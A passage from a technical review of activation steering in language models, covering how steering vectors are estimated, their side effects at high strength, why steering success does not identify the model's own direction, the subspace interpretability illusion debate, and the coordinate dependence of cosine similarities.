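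The vectors were precise but not very powerful, since 0.66 is below a partial shift on the raters' scale. Vectors made by subtracting entries in the model's table of word vectors did much worse, scoring 0.43 on sentences that suggested the target and raising perplexity by 1.42 on unrelated ones. This comparison is weak because the table belongs to the model's input, while the researchers added these vectors at layer 11.

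Wang and colleagues also averaged the vectors from five source words to one target, and the averaged vector steered related words that they had not used, such as "mortgage". Under the sum formula, this may be because averaging brings the vector closer to the target's direction. A single vector is the target's direction minus one source's direction. If all the directions are orthogonal and equally long, its cosine with the target's direction is 0.71. Averaging shrinks the combined source part to 0.45 times the length of one direction, which raises the cosine to 0.91.

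#### Removing shared variation

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* starts from the mean activation for the target concept and subtracts the average of the means for all available concepts. This cancels any confound that every concept's examples share, such as the style of the model that wrote them. It then scores each possible direction *u* by

(mean squared reading on the target's examples) − *r* × (mean squared reading on other concepts' examples)

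where readings are inner products with *u* after centring and *r* sets how strongly to penalise shared variation. The method keeps the highest-scoring directions, 32 in one default setting, and discards the part of the vector that lies outside them.

The corrected vector steered better than the centred vector when the researchers planted a confound in the training data. For ten AxBench concepts, they built one training set with a natural mix of topics and another in which about 90% of the examples came from one group of topics. Training on the skewed set lowered the centred vector's steering score from 0.565 to 0.306, and this vector had a cosine of 0.85 with the topic direction. The corrected vector had a cosine of only 0.07 with that direction and scored 0.543, which was 88% of its score when trained on the natural mix. Deleting the known topic direction gave a score of 0.583.

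The correction also raised the score on AxBench's concepts in Gemma-2-9B from 0.48 to 0.84, still below prompting's 1.03. On Big Five traits, it scored higher than prompting in all three models.

A vector that steers better is not necessarily a more accurate estimate of the feature's direction. If a concept's true direction has a cosine of 0.6 with a topic direction, removing the topic component leaves a vector with a cosine of 0.8 with the true direction. This vector is a worse estimate, but it may steer better because it no longer changes the topic. When directions overlap, the choice of vector depends on whether the goal is to reproduce the feature as the model represents it or to change one behaviour with few side effects.

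### Strength and side effects

Steering with a correctly estimated direction still changes the readings of features that overlap with it. These changes are proportional to the steering strength, so in a purely linear model, doubling the strength would double both the wanted and the unwanted effects. In a nonlinear network, small unwanted changes can have no effect on later neurons. For example, if another feature's reading starts at 0 and rises by 0.1 per unit of strength, a later neuron that responds only to readings above 0.5 stays inactive until the strength exceeds 5. A vector that seems free of side effects at low strength may therefore have them at the strength needed in practice.

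Probabilities can also change abruptly when the underlying log-odds change steadily. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, modelled how Llama-3.1-8B adopts a persona when the prompt contains *N* examples of it and a steering vector is active at strength *m*:

log-odds of the persona's answer = *c* + *am* + *bN*^(1−*α*)

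where *c*, *a*, *b* and *α* are constants fitted for each persona. The formula predicted the model's probabilities at strengths left out of the fitting with a correlation of 0.98, averaged over five personas.

Suppose a behaviour has a probability of 1% and each unit of steering strength adds 2 to its log-odds. The probability rises to 7% at a strength of 1, 36% at 2 and 80% at 3. Examples in the prompt also add to the log-odds, so a strength that has little effect in one conversation can make the behaviour likely in another. Bigelow and colleagues' formula describes average behaviour, so it is consistent with the finding that steering often has the opposite of its intended effect on individual inputs.

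High steering strengths also made open-ended answers worse, according to both GPT-4 and human readers, so Panickssery and colleagues restricted the range they used. They suggest that steering fewer, better-chosen tokens might allow larger changes for the same loss of quality.

Even at a strength of 1, steering may affect general knowledge more than the small drop in raw scores suggests. Panickssery and colleagues tested the steered 13B model on 570 questions from MMLU, a broad exam, after reducing each question to two options. The average probability of the correct answer was 0.63 without steering and 0.57 after subtracting the hallucination vector. Guessing gives 0.5 with two options, so subtracting the vector removed nearly half of the model's advantage over guessing, although the researchers describe the effects on MMLU as insignificant.

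Subtracting the vector for any of the six behaviours in the first table lowered the MMLU score, and adding it raised the score slightly in five cases. Because the behaviours are so different, these similar effects may come from something the vectors share, such as the answer format of their training pairs. An average over multiple-choice questions can also hide side effects. These would be easier to detect if each vector were tested at its intended strength on the kinds of text it is meant for, with a record of how often it has the opposite of the intended effect on individual inputs.

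## Whether a successful intervention identifies the model's own direction

Adding a difference vector often changes a model's behaviour in the intended way. This is only suggestive evidence that the model itself uses that direction, because other vectors may work just as well. In Braun and colleagues' experiments, vectors with cosines as low as 0.07 steered about equally well.

### Vectors with the same effect

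Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour can never single out one steering vector. A model computes the probability of each token from a number called its logit. For small changes, adding a vector *v* at strength *α* changes the logits by approximately

*αJv*

where the matrix *J* records how much each logit changes per unit change in each activation. If a vector *v*₀ has no effect on the logits, so that *Jv*₀ = 0, then *v* + *v*₀ steers exactly as *v* does. So does *v* plus any multiple of *v*₀, which gives infinitely many equivalent vectors.

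They tested this with five traits, including formality and sentiment, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. For each trait, they computed a mean difference *v* from 50 pairs of prompts, added a random vector orthogonal to *v*, and used classifiers to score the outputs on 100 new prompts. They measured the change as an effect size, the difference between two average scores divided by the scores' standard deviation. The average effect size was 0.119 in Llama and 0.131 in Qwen, and effects below 0.2 are usually considered negligible.

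A second test compared the mean difference with the first principal component of the same activations. Their cosine similarity ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but every effect size was below 0.27.

#### What the tests leave open

The argument is valid if a suitable *v*₀ exists, but the tests do not show that one does. In the first test, the added vectors had length 1, while *v* kept its natural length, which Venkatesh and Kurapath do not report. If that length was 10, adding one of them turned *v* by only 6 degrees, so similar outputs would be expected.

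An appendix compares vectors of equal length and measures the logits directly. Adding the orthogonal vector moved the logits between 0.54 and 1.05 times as far as adding *v* did, so later layers responded to it. Replacing *v* with a random vector of the same length disturbed the logits more, as Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise, but it also changes the activations by about √2 times as much. The effect of adding the orthogonal vector would therefore be about 0.71 times the effect of replacing *v* even if the model responded equally to every direction. The measured ratios were 0.67 to 0.73 for Qwen and 0.47 to 0.68 for Llama.

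The effect sizes also measure the difference between two steered outputs, not between steered and unsteered output. If steering barely changed a trait's score, any two vectors would seem equivalent. This could explain why two vectors with a cosine of −0.54 had similar effects on sentiment in Llama. Venkatesh and Kurapath do not explain how they chose the principal component's sign, which is arbitrary. If the component was reversed, it should have lowered the sentiment score where the mean difference raised it. Similar scores would then suggest that neither vector did much. The paper plots trait scores at a steering strength of zero but gives no effect sizes relative to them.

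Another test used prompts from other topics and genres. Some effect sizes for truthfulness and agreeableness were about 0.7, even on the original kind of prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to more variable classifier scores, but greater variability should reduce an effect size, because the standard deviation is in the denominator.

The matrix *J* also differs between prompts. Suppose the third entry of the activations has no effect for one prompt and the second entry has no effect for another. Each prompt then has its own *v*₀, but the two prompts may not share one. Venkatesh and Kurapath assume that prompts share such vectors but do not measure whether they do.

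They estimated the number of ineffective directions by counting those along which the activations hardly varied across 200 prompts. With one activation vector per prompt, 200 vectors can vary along at most 199 directions, so this method would count thousands of directions as ineffective in any layer with 4,096 dimensions. Moving activations along a direction in which they rarely vary may also have a large effect. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) checked more directly in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. They looked for directions in the residual stream of GPT-2-small, after layer 8, that don't affect any later component, and found none.

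#### One score cannot identify a vector

Even if every direction affects the logits, different steering vectors can have the same effect on a single score. Suppose a formality score rises by 2 for each unit of the first activation and by 1 for each unit of the second. The vectors (1, 0), (0, 2) and (2, −2) then all raise the score by 2. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, fixing the change in one such score leaves 4,095 dimensions of freedom, so two very different vectors can produce equally formal text. Measuring more outputs narrows the possibilities.

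### What matched pairs add

Matched pairs provide information that outputs alone do not. Suppose the activations for French inputs differ from those for their English partners by (1, 0, 3), and the model's output does not depend on the third entry. The vectors (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 3) steer identically, but only (1, 0, 3) is the difference in activations. Venkatesh and Kurapath allow the researcher to observe activations, but they define two vectors as equivalent if the outputs match. So their argument does not affect the earlier result that clean pairs recover a representation direction.

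The argument limits what one can conclude about how the model uses the direction. In this example, most of the correctly estimated direction lies along an entry that has no effect on the output. Someone who saw only that steering worked might think the model uses all of the direction to compute its output.

### The subspace illusion

An intervention can also succeed through a pathway that is normally inactive. Makelov and colleagues studied swaps like those in the sentiment experiments. For a direction *v* of length 1, an original vector *h* and another input's vector *h*′, the swap gives

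*h* + (*v*·*h*′ − *v*·*h*)*v*

Their example is a tiny network that takes a number *x* and computes three hidden values, (*x*, 0, *x*). Its output is twice the second value plus the third, which equals *x*. The first value never affects the output. The second would affect it but is always 0, so only the third carries *x* to the output.

The table shows what happens when the input is 1 and the swap copies from a run in which the input was 5.

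| Direction of the swap | Hidden values afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| No swap | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First value, (1, 0, 0) | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second value, (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third value, (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First and second together, (0.71, 0.71, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, the two inputs have different readings along the chosen direction only because their first values differ. The swap adds (2, 2, 0), which also changes the second value and therefore the output. The output is correct for an input of 5, although the swap did not change the third value, which normally carries the input. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

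A method that trains a direction to change the output can find such combinations, but subtraction cannot find this one because the difference between the two runs, (4, 0, 4), has no component along the inactive second value. Adding this difference gives (5, 0, 5), the same hidden values as a real input of 5. This protection is weaker when researchers add a difference vector in new contexts or at several times its natural length, since either can produce activations that no ordinary input would.

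#### The illusion in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in GPT-2-small, using unfinished sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. If Mary and John go shopping and John hands over some milk, the model should name Mary as the recipient, because her name has occurred only once. Earlier research had found that attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, record in layers 7 and 8 whether the repeated name came first or second. Heads in later layers use this record to pick the other name.

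Layer 8 also contains a block of 3,072 neurons that seemed to play little part in the task. These neurons feed into a residual stream with 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of their activations cannot affect anything later in the model. Makelov and colleagues trained one direction in this block, and another in the residual stream after layer 8, to make the model choose the wrong name. In each case, they replaced the activation's value along the direction with its value from a matching sentence that had the two names in the opposite order.

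| Component swapped | Reduction in log-odds of the right name | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Trained direction in the neuron block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that cannot affect later layers | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All activations in the neuron block | −8% | 0% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that three key heads do not read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
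| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

A reduction above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average. The direction in the neuron block had a sizeable effect, but most of that effect depended on a part of the direction that cannot influence later layers. Swapping the whole block, which copies any position signal it contains, did not make the wrong name more likely. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks.

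The neuron block might instead contain two real signals that normally cancel, with the swap isolating one of them. Makelov and colleagues consider this less likely, partly because they found an even more effective direction after replacing the block's weights with random numbers. They expect similar directions in most neuron blocks between two components that exchange a signal through the residual stream.

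#### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the main check can reject a genuine direction. In the tiny network, the genuine direction (0, 0, 1) is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along only the second part gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so 80% of the effect disappears.

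This figure depends on leaving the remaining part at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues rescaled such parts to length 1, which makes the output 5. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to increase the discrepancy, but a direct calculation shows that rescaling removes it. The check still does not distinguish the two directions in this network, because the illusory direction gives 2.6 without rescaling and, like the other direction, 5 with it. Since the network has only one output, the effective part of every direction points the same way. The neuron block in GPT-2 sends 768 numbers to later layers, so the check can be more informative there.

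Wu and colleagues also question whether there is an illusion. Activations normally vary along directions that have no later effect, so a genuine representation will often have a component along those directions. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the hidden values in the tiny network can turn the "illusory" direction into the genuine one. In a real transformer, such a rotation would have to mix a neuron block with the residual stream, which they consider a less natural description.

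The two groups also interpret the 4.2% figure differently. Wu and colleagues take it as a failure to find any relevant direction. They point out that lowering the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 would halve the log-odds but change almost nothing. But the right name was about 33 times as likely as the wrong one in these sentences, so removing 46.7% of the log-odds would leave it roughly 6 times as likely. This is a substantial shift for one component, even if it rarely changes the answer.

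Wu and colleagues' criticism of a second experiment is more convincing. To change GPT-2-XL's answer about where the Eiffel Tower is, Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction trained this way could simply make the model return the other fact's answer. Wu and colleagues recommend training on many examples and testing on different ones.

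Both groups agree about the residual stream. When Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment, one direction there changed 70% of the answers.

### When the mapping is too flexible

The swaps above change activations along straight lines. Researchers could also apply a nonlinear function to the activations, swap some of the resulting values and apply the function's inverse. If the outputs then change as an algorithm predicts, researchers may conclude that the network implements that algorithm.

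Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this test is too easy if any reversible function is allowed, because any network that solves a task can then match any algorithm that solves it. The theorem assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, that different inputs give different activations in every layer, that for every output each layer has some activation vector that produces it, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. These assumptions are fairly mild for language models.

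Roughly, the proof works because each activation vector identifies its input, so a sufficiently complicated function can act as a lookup table. It can identify the inputs involved in a swap, compute what the algorithm would output, and supply activations that produce that output. The network itself does not have to contain the algorithm's intermediate steps.

Sutter and colleagues also trained such functions on the task with two names, and the functions matched the algorithm perfectly even in language models with random, untrained weights. In a model with 410 million parameters, an eight-layer function matched the algorithm almost perfectly throughout the model's training, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. Linear functions matched the algorithm well only as the model learned the task. The nonlinear function failed when the test sentences used names absent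 from the training sentences.

Much of the test's value therefore depends on restricting the search to linear functions, which assumes that the model represents the variable linearly. This assumption seems reasonable so far, since *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable nonlinearly. But linear functions can also overfit. Sutter and colleagues found that these functions sometimes matched the algorithm more often than the model gave the right answer.

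A mean difference has much less freedom to overfit, because researchers don't adjust its direction to produce the desired output. They usually choose only the layer and the strength for that purpose.

### Cosines depend on coordinates

The cosine between a probe and a steering vector depends on the coordinates, although researchers often take a high value as evidence that both have found the model's direction. The two kinds of vector transform differently, as in the earlier example of doubled activations. Yao and colleagues give the general rule that if an invertible matrix *A* changes the coordinates of a layer, a displacement *v* becomes *Av*, while a readout direction *r* becomes (*A*ᵀ)⁻¹*r*. This preserves the inner product *r*·*v* but generally changes the cosine.

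The next table shows what happens to two pairs of vectors when someone doubles the second entry of every activation vector and adjusts the next layer to compensate. Both pairs start as (1, 1) and (1, −0.5).

| What the vectors are | Vectors afterwards | Cosine before | Cosine after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steering vectors | (1, 2) and (1, −1) | 0.32 | −0.32 |
| A steering vector and a probe | (1, 2) and (1, −0.25) | 0.32 | 0.22 |

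The cosine between the two steering vectors even changes sign. In the second row, the inner product is 0.5 both before and after. Adding the steering vector raises the probe's reading by this amount, so the inner product is more useful than the cosine for checking whether a probe detects what a steering vector adds.

Yao and colleagues accept that a cosine computed in a trained model's own coordinates is a fact about that model, because its weights are fixed. But they want researchers to check that the result is stable across training runs before drawing a more general conclusion.

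The problem is most serious inside attention heads. A head takes the inner product of a query vector and a key vector, so multiplying all its queries by one matrix and all its keys by the inverse transpose leaves the result unchanged. This can change the cosines between keys without changing what the model computes. Some position encodings allow fewer such changes but do not remove the problem. These changes do not affect the residual stream, where most steering takes place. Normalisation layers there also divide by ordinary length, so stretching a single axis would usually change the outputs. This gives some justification for using ordinary angles in the residual stream.

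Even with an agreed inner product, such as Park and colleagues' causal inner product, a probe and a steering vector can point in different directions and both be correct. In the earlier example with truth and formality, the best classifier's direction was 35 degrees from the truth direction.

### Tests of causal use

A successful intervention is better evidence if the vector also works on counterfactual pairs that weren't used to build it. The new pairs should differ in wording and subject as well as in the examples. This test can expose a mapping that has memorised its training data, as it did when Sutter and colleagues' mapping failed on new names. It does not rule out an inactive pathway, because Makelov and colleagues' direction in the neuron block still had its effect on new names, objects, places and sentence templates.

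Researchers should also measure outputs that the feature should not change, since one score cannot identify a vector. For a vector from English to French, they could check whether the gender of the predicted noun changes. The steered output should match the output on the real counterfactual input, including its side effects, rather than have none, because a real French input also interferes with overlapping features. Comparisons with unsteered output and with random vectors of the same length would show how much of the match is due to the chosen vector.

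The most informative test of an intervention is to predict its effects inside the model. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions does not establish where a network represents a variable. In the tiny network, the genuine and illusory swaps both produced an output of 5, but the illusory swap set the second hidden value, which is 0 on every ordinary input, to 2. With a difference vector, one can compare later-layer activations after steering with those on the real counterfactual input. If steering relies on a normally inactive pathway, the two sets of activations should differ somewhere along it.

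Makelov and colleagues made a more specific prediction for the direction in GPT-2's residual stream. If the model uses this direction to record the position of the repeated name, the heads that detect the repetition should write to it, and the heads that choose a name should read from it. They confirmed the first part by measuring which heads contributed to the direction. For the second, they calculated the change in the residual stream that would most strongly shift three of the name-choosing heads from one name to the other. This change had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the trained direction, compared with about 0.03 for a typical pair of random directions. The calculated and trained directions are both directions of change in the same layer, so comparing them does not require treating a probe as a steering vector, but it does assume that Euclidean angles are meaningful there.

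This test was possible because earlier work had identified the heads involved. For traits such as honesty or sycophancy, researchers usually do not know which components should write to a direction or read from it.
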